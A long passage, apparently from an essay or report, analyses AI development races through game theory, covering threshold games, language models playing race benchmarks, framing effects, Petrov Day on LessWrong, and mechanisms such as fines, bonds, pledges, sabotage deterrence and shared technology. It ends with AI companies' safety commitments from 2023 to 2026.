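| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups had little reason to pay in the lower two rows. In the top row, paying was worth five times as much as doing nothing, but only half of the groups managed it. A severe shared danger made people cooperate more, but not reliably, because each student did best if the other five covered the cost.

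Players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much their group had to contribute. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let groups of ten make proposals and pledges before contributing, and varied how much the groups knew about this threshold and about the loss from missing it. When the groups knew the threshold, most of them reached it, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, contributions collapsed and almost every group fell short.

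A simple example shows why the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Suppose each of ten players loses 20 if the group misses the threshold, and each unit contributed costs the giver 1. If everyone knows the threshold and the group is one unit short, contributing that unit saves the giver 20. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 units, one more unit lowers the chance of missing it by 1 percentage point. That is worth 2 to the group but only 0.2 to the giver, so nobody wants to contribute, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the range is only 10 units wide, the same unit is worth 2 to the giver, and contributing makes sense again.

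In this example the change comes at a range of 20 units. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) found such a dividing line in a later experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points*. Groups with a narrow range often avoided disaster, while those with a wide range almost never did.

AI developers face the kind of uncertainty that undermined cooperation in the climate games, since nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it could cause a catastrophe. If the result carries over, research that identifies this threshold would do more for restraint than further arguments about how terrible a catastrophe would be. But no player in the climate games could win a prize by being the first to stop contributing, so the games probably make restraint look easier than it would be in an AI race.

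### Language models as players

Language models can also play these games, at lower cost than people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the race game designed by Fernández Domingos and Han, who also worked on this study. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, at 17 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average of 56 percent, and three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

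Players with similar averages can still behave differently. People's choices depended mostly on the opponent's last move, whereas no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest level of risk and almost never at the highest, while people's choices differed little between the two. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among the human players, but every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

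Some models may play the game without being able to reliably work out the effects of their moves. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 percent. Pham and colleagues didn't report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, so it is unclear how well those would have done.

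Instructions also had a large effect. Pham and colleagues gave five of the seven models a description of their company's boss, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious boss to the most risk-loving one raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. With people, a measured taste for risk had not predicted choices. The results are therefore better evidence of how a model responds to its prompt than of how an AI company would behave in a race.

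*GT-HarmBench* covers more kinds of game but only one move in each. Each of 15 models, released before 2026, played the benchmark's 1,535 scenarios against a copy of itself. On average, they reached the best joint outcome in 77 percent of the chicken scenarios, 57 percent of the stag hunts and 47 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas. Results differed widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 98 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2 percent.

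The most striking result came from the stag hunt, where many models chose the safe option, as a frightened party would, even with no temptation to defect. They were more careful in the game of chicken.

The researchers also added an institution to the stories. When a trusted mediator privately recommended a move to each side, six models reached the best joint outcome 31 percentage points more often. Binding contracts added only 3 points overall. In chicken, they raised the share of head-on crashes from 6 to 38 percent, because models that were told the other side would swerve often drove straight on. Non-binding messages raised it to 26 percent. A promise to hold back reassures a partner in a stag hunt, but in chicken it signals that racing is safe. These figures are a warning to check which game the parties are playing. They don't estimate how well real mediators or contracts work, since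 both existed only as a few sentences in a prompt.

### How the description changes the game

People facing the same payoffs can behave differently when the game has a different name. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford students play a seven-round prisoner's dilemma, telling some that it was the Wall Street Game and others that it was the Community Game. About a third cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game, compared with about two thirds in the Community Game. Residence staff had picked out the students they thought most and least likely to cooperate, but these two groups behaved much the same.

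A game's name could affect how people play by making them kinder, or by changing what they expect from the other player. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012), in *Social Framing Effects: Preferences or Beliefs?*, found that the effect disappeared when one player saw the other's choice before moving and so had nothing to guess. This suggests that the name works by changing expectations. It also suggests that many people who play a prisoner's dilemma for money are really in a stag hunt, because they would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one.

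In an arms race, a party's best choice can depend on how likely it thinks its rivals are to hold back. If the race is a stag hunt, for example, holding back might be the better choice when the other side is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. A party that expects two thirds of rivals to hold back should then hold back too, and one that expects only a third to do so should race.

Language models also respond to how a game is described. When *GT-HarmBench* added explicit payoffs to its stories about prisoner's dilemmas and chicken, models reached the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often. When it removed the story and left only the numbers, models chose the equilibrium move, defection, in 91 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas. Models are trained on many textbooks in which defection is the right answer, so this isn't evidence about people. It does show that using a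 payoff table to ask what somebody would do can affect the answer.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) raised the same concern about public debate in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They worried that talk of a race could make cooperation less likely even if no race was under way, and could help start one. They suggested describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

The American "missile gap" is a real case of mistaken claims about an arms race. In the late 1950s many American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, said that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range missiles, when the United States was well ahead. Kennedy's administration learned this in 1961 and still built a large missile force. It is hard to say how much these claims contributed, because the country might have built many of those missiles anyway.

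The race argument has the same difficulty. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the race language partly reflected real changes, such as competition for researchers and China's announced ambitions. If a rival is already racing, calling the situation something else won't slow the rival and may delay a sensible response. The experiments are good evidence that words affect what strangers expect from each other in a game for small sums. A government can also draw on spies and satellites, although it may learn little from them about whether a rival would accept a pause.

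### Two games for an audience

The economist Martin Shubik described a well-known teaching game in *The Dollar Auction Game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also pays their bid and gets nothing. Suppose the bids stand at 95 cents and a dollar. The person who bid 95 cents loses all of it by stopping, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. If they bid $1.05, the rival stands to lose a dollar and has the same reason to go on. Shubik reported that the two bidders often paid between three and five dollars in total.

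The auction shows how people can end up spending more than the prize is worth, although each bid looks reasonable when they make it. Agreeing early is much cheaper. If two bidders arranged beforehand that one would bid 5 cents and share the dollar, they would gain 95 cents between them. Applied to an AI race, the auction best illustrates why a laggard that has spent a fortune may refuse to stop. The comparison is limited because the auction endangers no one outside it and both bidders can see every bid.

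Petrov Day teaches something else. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of American nuclear missiles was a false alarm, and so may have prevented a war. Since 2019, according to LessWrong's *Petrov Day*, the online forum LessWrong has marked the date by letting some of its users take down the site's front page. The rules have changed from year to year:

| Year | Who could act | What happened |
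|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 users with codes | Nobody used a valid code |
| 2020 | 270 users with personal codes | One user took the page down |
| 2021 | 100 users each from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, who could take down the other group's home page | Nobody did |
| 2022 | Anyone with enough karma (points for well-liked posts); the minimum fell every hour | The page went down twice |
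| 2023 | No button; a poll on Petrov's virtues, then a link that let one user settle the matter alone | No front page at risk |
| 2024 | "Generals" on two sides, guided by hourly and sometimes faulty reports of missiles | No general launched |

In *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020*, Pace (2020) told 270 users that he had chosen them as people he could rely on. Someone then created an account that looked like an administrator's and told several of them they had to enter their codes to keep the page up, and one of them believed it.

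*Petrov Day Retrospective 2022* (2022) reports that the page went down after just under three hours because a programming error let users with no karma press the button. The organisers restored it, but it went down again after 21 and a half hours, when the minimum karma required had fallen to 200 and 1,504 users could press the button. Presses were anonymous that year, so nobody knows who did it or why. One reader admitted that he and a friend had planned to press the button for fun but lost interest after the first outage.

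These failures have little to do with temptation or fear. A user gains nothing from taking down a website except perhaps a moment's amusement, so pressing the button isn't defection in a prisoner's dilemma. The game better illustrates the arithmetic behind the unilateralist's curse. If each user has one chance in a thousand of pressing the button, through malice, a joke or a mistake, the chance that somebody does is 12 percent with 125 users and 78 percent with 1,504. The two failures with a known cause, one a trick and the other a bug, also show that choosing trustworthy people carefully isn't enough to prevent failure.

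The button is a much less useful measure of trustworthiness. One reader quoted in *How would you run the Petrov Day game* objected that the participants hadn't volunteered, that the organisers would know their names, and that they were mostly learning that others would hate them if they pressed it. The organisers later let users opt out, and 35 did in 2022. They also noted that 335 users with more than 300 points had visited the site that day and none of them seemed to have pressed the button. But a user with that many points could have waited for the points minimum to fall to hide among a larger crowd.

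Even a game in which nobody defects may not show much. Nobody pressed the button in 2021, but an organiser writing in *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) felt that the event had failed because they hadn't found 200 people who wanted to take part in the ritual. *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (2024) reports that every hourly message in that year's game said no missiles were coming, and that the generals received karma for their service. A commenter on that post thought the game had become too easy, because everyone on the forum had learned that the answer was not to launch.

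Restraint is harder to maintain when players can gain by attacking. On one Petrov Day, an organiser on Facebook promised $100 to each of two charities unless someone "nuked" one of them. If only one charity was hit, it would get nothing and the other would get $300. Someone attacked 37 minutes before midnight. One event is weak evidence, but a player who cared mainly about one of the charities, or about the total donated, had a reason to attack.

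Petrov's own story doesn't fit the lesson neatly either. Some LessWrong users have pointed out that he broke the rules he had agreed to follow and trusted his own judgement. He acted alone to prevent a catastrophe, so "never act alone" is the wrong moral.

### What two players and two buttons leave out

A payoff table can show in a few minutes that sensible people who all prefer the same outcome may still fail to reach it. It also shows why the remedy depends on which game they are playing.

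The table achieves this by limiting each side to two choices, holding or racing. An AI company has many options in between, such as training at half speed, delaying a release, or moving researchers to safety work while its competitors do less. Such partial restraint may lead rivals to slow down partly too, as in Gan's model, but a game with only two choices can't show this.

Most teaching games also give both players the same payoffs. A class that has played only the standard prisoner's dilemma may conclude that the two sides just need to trust each other, and miss the argument over whether a pause should freeze the leader's advantage.

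These games and experiments also leave out hidden moves. On Petrov Day, everyone can see that the page is down. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, each player saw the other's last move on the screen. Real breaches can stay hidden for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did. A teacher can add secrecy by letting players choose in private and revealing each move three rounds later, which gives a cheat time to get ahead.

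A printed payoff table leaves out players' disagreement about the payoffs, and this is the hardest omission to notice. In the RAND model, assuming greater harm from a catastrophe is enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. People who disagree about AI mostly disagree about numbers of this kind, but a printed table fixes them before the game begins. If players wrote down their own payoffs first, they would see whether they were playing the same game.

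Role-playing exercises include much of what simple games leave out. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act for governments and technology companies over several years of imagined AI progress, and facilitators decide what follows from their moves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Races often made the situation unstable. Players reached international agreements, but these were not always robust, and weak computer security or a sudden crisis could change the course of a game.

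Players in such an exercise can negotiate, bluff and slow down by degrees, so they probably learn more about the politics of restraint than they would by pressing a button. Researchers learn less from any single result, because the facilitators' own beliefs about AI influence what happens and every group takes a different path. They also can't infer from 43 games how often a real agreement would fail. The exercise is most useful for producing possibilities that a simpler experiment could then test one at a time.

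## How elaborate mechanisms compare with the simple games

Fines, bonds, pledges and treaties are all meant to make restraint the better choice by changing one or more of the four payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma from the opening section (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) shows how large the change has to be, but it leaves out who would make the change and how anyone would learn of a breach.

### Fines

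Suppose a regulator fines any developer that races. If the rival holds, racing brings 5 minus the fine and holding brings 3, so the fine has to exceed 2 to deter racing. If the rival races, the fine only has to exceed 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes holding dominant. A fine of 1.5 turns the game into chicken, because T becomes 3.5 and P becomes −0.5, while R is still 3 and S is still 0. Each developer then does best by racing while the other holds, even after paying the fine.

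Regulators don't catch every breach. To deter breaches, the fine has to exceed 5 if they catch 40 percent and 20 if they catch 10 percent. A successful racer's entire payoff is only 5. A company can't pay more than it has, so if the most it can pay is 8, regulators must catch more than a quarter of breaches. If they catch 40 percent but also wrongly fine 10 percent of honest developers, the fine has to exceed 6.7, and honest developers lose some of what they gain from the restraint.

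A subsidy of more than 2 for holding would change the choice as effectively as a fine, but somebody would have to pay it for as long as the restraint lasted, whereas nobody has to pay a fine that deters defection.

Fines also help when developers defect out of fear. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a fine of 1 lowers how confident a developer must be that the other will hold from 67 to 33 percent. In deadlock, a fine above 4 would force both developers to hold, but each would then get 1 instead of 3. They would never agree to such a fine, so an outside authority would have to impose it, which a government can do to companies but nobody can do to the United States or China.

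### A bond that the first to deploy can lose

A fine also comes too late if the breach has already decided the race or caused a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* deals with this by collecting the money beforehand. Tan, its author, argues that a shared disaster cancels out when a player compares going first with coming second. A penalty that falls only on the player that goes first doesn't cancel. If that penalty is L, a player prefers to go first when

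V > [I + (1 − π)L] / π.

With the earlier numbers (a cost of deploying I = 8, a chance of a safe system π = 0.8 and a loss to each player from a disaster D = 100), the player goes first without a penalty once AGI is worth more than 10. Deployment is worthwhile for the two players together only if AGI is worth more than 60, because both would suffer the disaster. A penalty of 200 raises the first player's threshold to 60. In general, the penalty has to be twice each player's loss from the disaster to make the two thresholds match.

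Nobody would be left to collect such a sum after an extinction, so Tan has the developer deposit it with an independent custodian before deploying. The custodian returns the money if the deployment proves safe. A developer that deploys without an independent safety certificate loses the money whether or not a disaster follows.

Tan's formula doesn't quite match this description, because the developer loses the bond only when the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20 percent of the time here. If deploying without a certificate always meant losing the bond, a bond of 40, a fifth of the size he derives, would raise the threshold to 60. That would make the scheme more practical than he suggests, as long as developers can't get a certificate through payment or pressure.

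Even a fifth of the cost of global ruin is more than anyone could deposit. Tan concedes that his full sum would exceed the balance sheet of any company or state, and he thinks the bond works best against disasters that people would survive, such as a failure of critical infrastructure. A smaller bond would still delay deployment somewhat. But a state that expects victory to bring lasting dominance may accept losing the bond. The state would also have to deposit the money with a custodian it couldn't later pressure into returning it.

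### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to give the loser a share of the prize. With D at 100, a 42 percent share also raises the threshold to 60. With D at 1,000, the two players' joint threshold is much higher, and the loser needs a 49 percent share. If they split the prize equally, neither gains by going first, however much AGI is worth.

The RAND model requires a smaller transfer because joint restraint only has to be stable. In the example with a shared cost of 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the winner gets 100 and the loser 20. If the winner hands over 24, the gap in their payoffs shrinks from 80 to 32 and the game becomes a stag hunt.

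Sharing the prize reduces temptation by making victory worth less, and it reduces fear by making defeat less bad. A bond reduces only temptation. Tan describes the windfall clause, a proposal to redistribute extraordinary profits from AI, as a treaty mechanism. As with any guarantee to share the benefits of AGI, the losers have to rely on it after they have lost. They can't enforce it if the winner's advantage is decisive, so the guarantee is least believable when they need it most. They probably can enforce it if the advantage is smaller, but then they had less to fear from losing.

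### Conditional pledges and assurance contracts

A developer that fears being the only one to hold can make its promise conditional: it will hold only if its rival signs the same promise. If the promises bind, signing changes the prisoner's dilemma to this:

| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A refuses | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

No developer has to hold back alone, so the sucker's payoff disappears and signing can't leave a developer worse off. But if each developer expects the other to refuse, neither gains anything by signing, so both may refuse out of indifference or because signing takes some trouble.

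In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that an organiser promise signers a bonus if too few parties sign. With a bonus of 0.5, a developer that signs alone gets 1.5 and one that refuses gets 1, so signing is now strictly better whatever the rival does. If both sign, the organiser pays nothing.

With more than two parties, the organiser has to decide how many signatures the contract needs to take effect. In the earlier example of ten developers, each holder loses 5 and gives each of the others 2. If the threshold is four and four developers have signed, a fifth would get 3 by joining and 8 by staying out, so the contract may well stop at four. Requiring all ten signatures solves this, because each developer then chooses between 13 and 0. But it also gives every developer a veto, and if one refuses by mistake,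 the organiser owes bonuses to everybody who signed.

A developer with deadlock payoffs prefers a race to the agreement, so it would deliberately refuse to join. No bonus for failure would persuade it, because it can already make the agreement fail by itself.

The larger difficulty comes after everyone has signed. Assurance contracts suit fundraising because a donor's money can be locked in an account until enough others have paid. A developer can't deposit six months of restraint in advance. Once the pledge takes effect, the developer still has the original choice between 5 for defecting and 3 for restraint. In a stag hunt, being free to defect does no harm, but in a prisoner's dilemma the pledge needs a penalty above 2, which again requires fines or bonds. Companies that sign such a pledge may also face the antitrust objection.

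### When regulation helps and when it harms

The mechanisms so far assume that somebody knows racing is harmful. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when racing is harmful. Their model is the basis for the laboratory race described in the previous section, which Han later helped design.

Two developers compete for supremacy in some field of AI over W rounds. In each round a developer can take precautions, which cost it c, or skip them and move s times as fast. They split each round's market benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize B. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything. In each round others may also discover that it is skipping them, in which case it earns nothing that round. Most examples use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000.

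The developers belong to a population, usually of 100, and instead of calculating, they tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more. A strategy that spreads this way may not be the one that would earn the population the most if everyone used it.

In a short race of 100 rounds, the prize is so large that the market's benefit and the cost of precautions hardly matter. The model then comes down to a two-by-two table. With s = 1.5, and with payoffs per round scaled so that two careful developers get 1 each, the formulas give:

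| Chance of a setback | T | R | P | S | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | Deadlock | Skipping precautions |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Skipping precautions |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Stag hunt | Skipping precautions |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | Stag hunt | Precautions |

Han and colleagues find that regulation improves the result only when the risk is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), which are 33 and 78 percent here. Regulation makes developers worse off below that range, because they would get the same prize sooner if everyone skipped precautions. It isn't needed above the range, because careful behaviour spreads without it.

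The two stag hunts in the table have different outcomes because they require different amounts of trust. At a risk of 70 percent, a careful developer needs to be 82 percent sure that its rival is careful too, but at a risk of 90 percent it needs to be only 18 percent sure.

In a race of a million rounds, the market's benefit matters more than the prize, and the model can support the opposite policy. With a 50 percent chance of exposure in each round, the formulas imply that careful behaviour becomes dominant at any level of risk. At risks below 33 percent, though, the developers would have earned more by skipping precautions, so Han and colleagues suggest monitoring them less.

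This advice depends on the model's definition of welfare as the developers' own average earnings. In an extension, all the racers share the setback, but an accident that mainly harms the public would still have little effect on measured welfare. The low-risk zone may fairly describe a race to build a better translation app, but it is a poor guide to AI that could kill people outside the race. In a draft paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) also object that the approach leaves out strategic choice and relies on something like natural selection to weed out unsafe developers. A government makes a strategic choice about whether to race, and it won't wait to see which of a hundred rivals survives before deciding.

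More elaborate models add two findings to those of a two-player game. With more teams, regulation helps under a wider range of conditions, and there are no longer any conditions under which careful behaviour spreads unaided, because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless team. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that unsafe development becomes less common when a few developers have many more connections than the rest. Regulators might then need to influence only those few, assuming the others would copy them, but a rival government might not.

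### Punishment and rewards from rivals

Developers might also police one another. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added two strategies to the same race. A punisher always takes precautions and slows down any rival that skipped them in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarder speeds up careful rivals, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Both lose some of their own speed by doing so.

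If a punisher can completely halt its rival's development and its own, and so give up its own chance of winning, careful behaviour prevails wherever regulation helps. Weaker punishment is less reliable, and under some conditions punishment holds back innovation that would have been worth the risk. Han and colleagues find that rewards can produce safe choices in several scenarios without this drawback, while also speeding up development.

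In the opening table, punishment lowers T and P, while rewards raise R. Neither needs a government, but each developer must be able to see whether its rivals are taking precautions.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues' model, described earlier, suggested that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) is less pessimistic about revealing capabilities. In its model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners.

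Which effect is larger depends on how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that in an earlier version of the model, publishing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly competitive and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that kind of race, since the team with the highest score always won. The two models therefore disagree less than they seem to, but how much a small lead would matter in a race to AGI is still an open question.

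Tan notes that a leader can be careful if monitoring shows that its rival can't deploy for a long time, but worries that a laggard who sees that the leader is nearly ready may deploy an unsafe system while it still can. He recommends combining monitoring with a share of the prize for the laggard, so that it has something to lose by rushing.

### Technology in return for restraint

In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader and a laggard strike a bargain. The laggard stops its own research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader will reach transformative AI first. The laggard saves the cost of research and avoids accidents, because it receives only technology that the leader has already tested. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

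The bargain can fail because the gap between leader and laggard is too small or too large. In one example, each player researching has a 40 percent chance of a discovery per round, and the payoff is 1 per round for winning and −4 for losing. The bargain works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and with a gap of three or more, the leader feels safe enough to keep its discoveries. In other cases any sufficiently large gap works, either because a distant laggard gives up anyway or because the leader badly wants to avoid the accidents it would cause. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, the bargain fails whatever the gap.

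Stafford and Trager explain why paying the laggard to stop racing tends to fail. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race.

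Like Aschenbrenner, they take nuclear non-proliferation as their model. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though alliances also explain some of that restraint. Critics worry that help with civilian nuclear power has spread weapons technology, and safe knowledge is probably harder to separate from dangerous knowledge in AI.

Unlike many proposals, this one needs no outside enforcer, and in extensions of the model it can still work when monitoring is imperfect. But the laggard has to accept that the leader will win. A government that expects the winner to dominate it permanently is unlikely to accept losing in return for a steady supply of older discoveries.

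### The price of computing power

Jensen and colleagues ask whether a government could make AI safer by changing the price of computing power. In their model, each developer divides the computing power it buys between performance and safety. The result depends on how quickly safety improves with computing power (α), how quickly performance improves with it (β), and how much harder safety becomes as performance rises (θ).

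If two identical developers pay the same price, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only when

θ > α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the boundary is θ = 1, and a developer quadruples its computing power without changing how it divides that power. If θ is 1.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29 percent. If θ is 0.5, they rise by 41 percent. A tax on chips would help in the first case and do harm in the second. Jensen and colleagues could cite some evidence on α and β, but there is no agreed measurement of θ for the most capable systems.

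Subsidising one developer can also make the race either safer or more dangerous. A small subsidy may only intensify the race, but a large enough one puts that developer so far ahead that it can win and still spend heavily on safety. Subsidising a developer that takes safety more seriously usually works if it is much more cautious than its rivals, but often backfires if it is only slightly more so. This should worry governments hoping to back the responsible side, since the leading labs all claim to be careful and outsiders would struggle to rank them. If the race is between countries, the rival country would also see the subsidy as an attempt to win.

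The two-by-two table could not have produced these results, because everyone in this model is racing and the only question is how.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that can't fine its rival may still be able to damage the rival's equipment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They can start with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter every state from making such a bid.

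Sabotage lowers T, the payoff in the opening table for racing while the rival holds. If a sabotaged racer ends up with −1, racing alone is worse than joint restraint when sabotage succeeds more than a third of the time. For a decisive prize, with T at 50, sabotage must succeed more than 92 percent of the time to make racing alone worse.

The rival must also be willing to carry out its threat of sabotage. Suppose sabotage always works and restores the payoff of 3, unless it starts a war, which is worth −20. A state that would otherwise get 0 should attack only if the chance of war is below 13 percent. If losing the race is worth −18, it should attack even if the chance of war is 90 percent. The threat is therefore most credible from the state that most fears losing, which is also the state most likely to attack on a false alarm.

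Analysts at RAND were among those who doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation answers an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would have to come before the AI project succeeds, at a point that neither side can easily identify if progress is gradual. The racer can hide its work, spread it over many sites or protect it better. A cyberattack may delay the project by only a few months. A state that can't tell a commercial data centre from a bid for dominance may attack the wrong one.

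The proposal already addresses some of this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to tell one another what would trigger each level of response, build large data centres away from cities and allow inspections. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, largely on the grounds, as its title suggests, that the alternatives may be worse. That may be true, but each of these measures requires rivals to cooperate. States that can agree on triggers and let inspectors in have already solved much of the problem that sabotage was supposed to solve.

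### Joining and complying

| Mechanism | What somebody must know | Who enforces it | Cause it addresses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Who has raced | A regulator or court | Temptation, and fear if it binds everyone | Too few breaches caught, or a winner beyond its reach |
| Bond | Whether the system has a sound safety certificate | A certifier and a custodian | Temptation | Too large to deposit, or worth losing |
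| Shared prize | Who won and how much | Whoever can still compel the winner | Temptation and fear | The winner refuses to pay |
| Conditional pledge | Who has signed | Nobody, unless a penalty backs it | Fear | Racing still pays once all have signed |
| Peer sanctions and rewards | Who is cutting corners | Other developers | Temptation | Costly to give; sanctions can suppress useful work |
| Published capabilities | How far apart rivals are | Inspectors or the parties | Fear, if the gap is large | Close rivals cut corners |
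| Shared technology | The gap, and whether the laggard has stopped | Each side, by threatening to race | Temptation and fear | The gap is the wrong size |
| Dearer computing power | How much harder safety gets as AI improves | A government or chip supplier | None directly; it changes how carefully developers race | It makes developers less safe |
| Threat of sabotage | When a rival is close to a decisive lead | The rival state | Temptation | False alarms, hidden projects, war |

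A party that thinks restraint is a mistake will still think so under any of these mechanisms. A fine can force that party to comply, but the party won't voluntarily agree to be fined.

The models of information, shared technology and computing prices add the most to the simple table. They show that a sensible-looking policy can backfire and which quantity determines whether it will. The bond and the conditional pledge add less, because their sizes can be calculated with a few subtractions and whether they work depends mostly on who enforces them.

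Aarne and Petrie use a game with only two choices to judge a much more elaborate design, the chip-monitoring system described earlier. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth U, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first to defect wins it, the agreement is stable when

U × (1 − p) × w < 1.

With U at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, w must be below 74 percent. Fast detection can probably keep it there. Chips that block forbidden training are harder to cheat, but a state that found a way around them could gain a larger lead while its rivals' chips still blocked that training. Counting defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look somewhat more stable than it is.

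It is harder to get a party to join an agreement than to keep it in one. With these numbers, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning the race would refuse to join. It would sign only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 17 percent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer the leader concessions.

The leading country in the earlier section on objections to restraint valued a race at 8 and a cap on both countries at −10, so it was in deadlock. Its rival valued the race at −88 and the cap at −10. If the rival made concessions worth 20, the cap would be worth 10 to the leader and −30 to the rival, and both would prefer it to a race.

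But the leader would still get 32 by racing while its rival held, so the concessions have turned a deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma. A guaranteed fine of 23 on any country that raced would turn that into a stag hunt, but the leader would have to be 99 percent sure that its rival would hold, because it would still lose so much if the rival raced. With a fine of 50, 62 percent would be enough. These figures take only a few minutes to work out from a payoff table, but the fines would require a body able to impose them on both countries.

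## How AI companies have behaved, 2023 to December 2026

No authority can yet fine every leading AI developer for racing, so the companies have mostly set their own limits. Their record shows what they promised, when they changed their promises and, less clearly, what they gave up. It can't show what they would do if they were sure their rivals had stopped, because that has never happened. Only in that situation would a company that races because it fears falling behind act differently from one that races to get ahead.

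### Early promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading lab stopped, but none had promised to. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI. His signature reveals little about his motives, since he could have wanted a general pause or time to catch up.

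Amodei has since given a reason for carrying on that has nothing to do with rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause "made little sense back then". The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, so he thinks safety researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. That fits the third explanation, that the restraint is a mistake, although he wrote it three years later and may remember his reasons as better than they were.

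In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define thresholds above which the risk from its models would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below them. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, so it may never have to give up a model.

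The signatories had agreed to publish their thresholds by a summit in Paris in February 2025. This deadline was the easiest part of the agreement to check, and several of them missed it. That was a broken promise, but the delay is more likely a sign of low priority than of a decision to race.

### Two escape clauses

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which safeguards its models need. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

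When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

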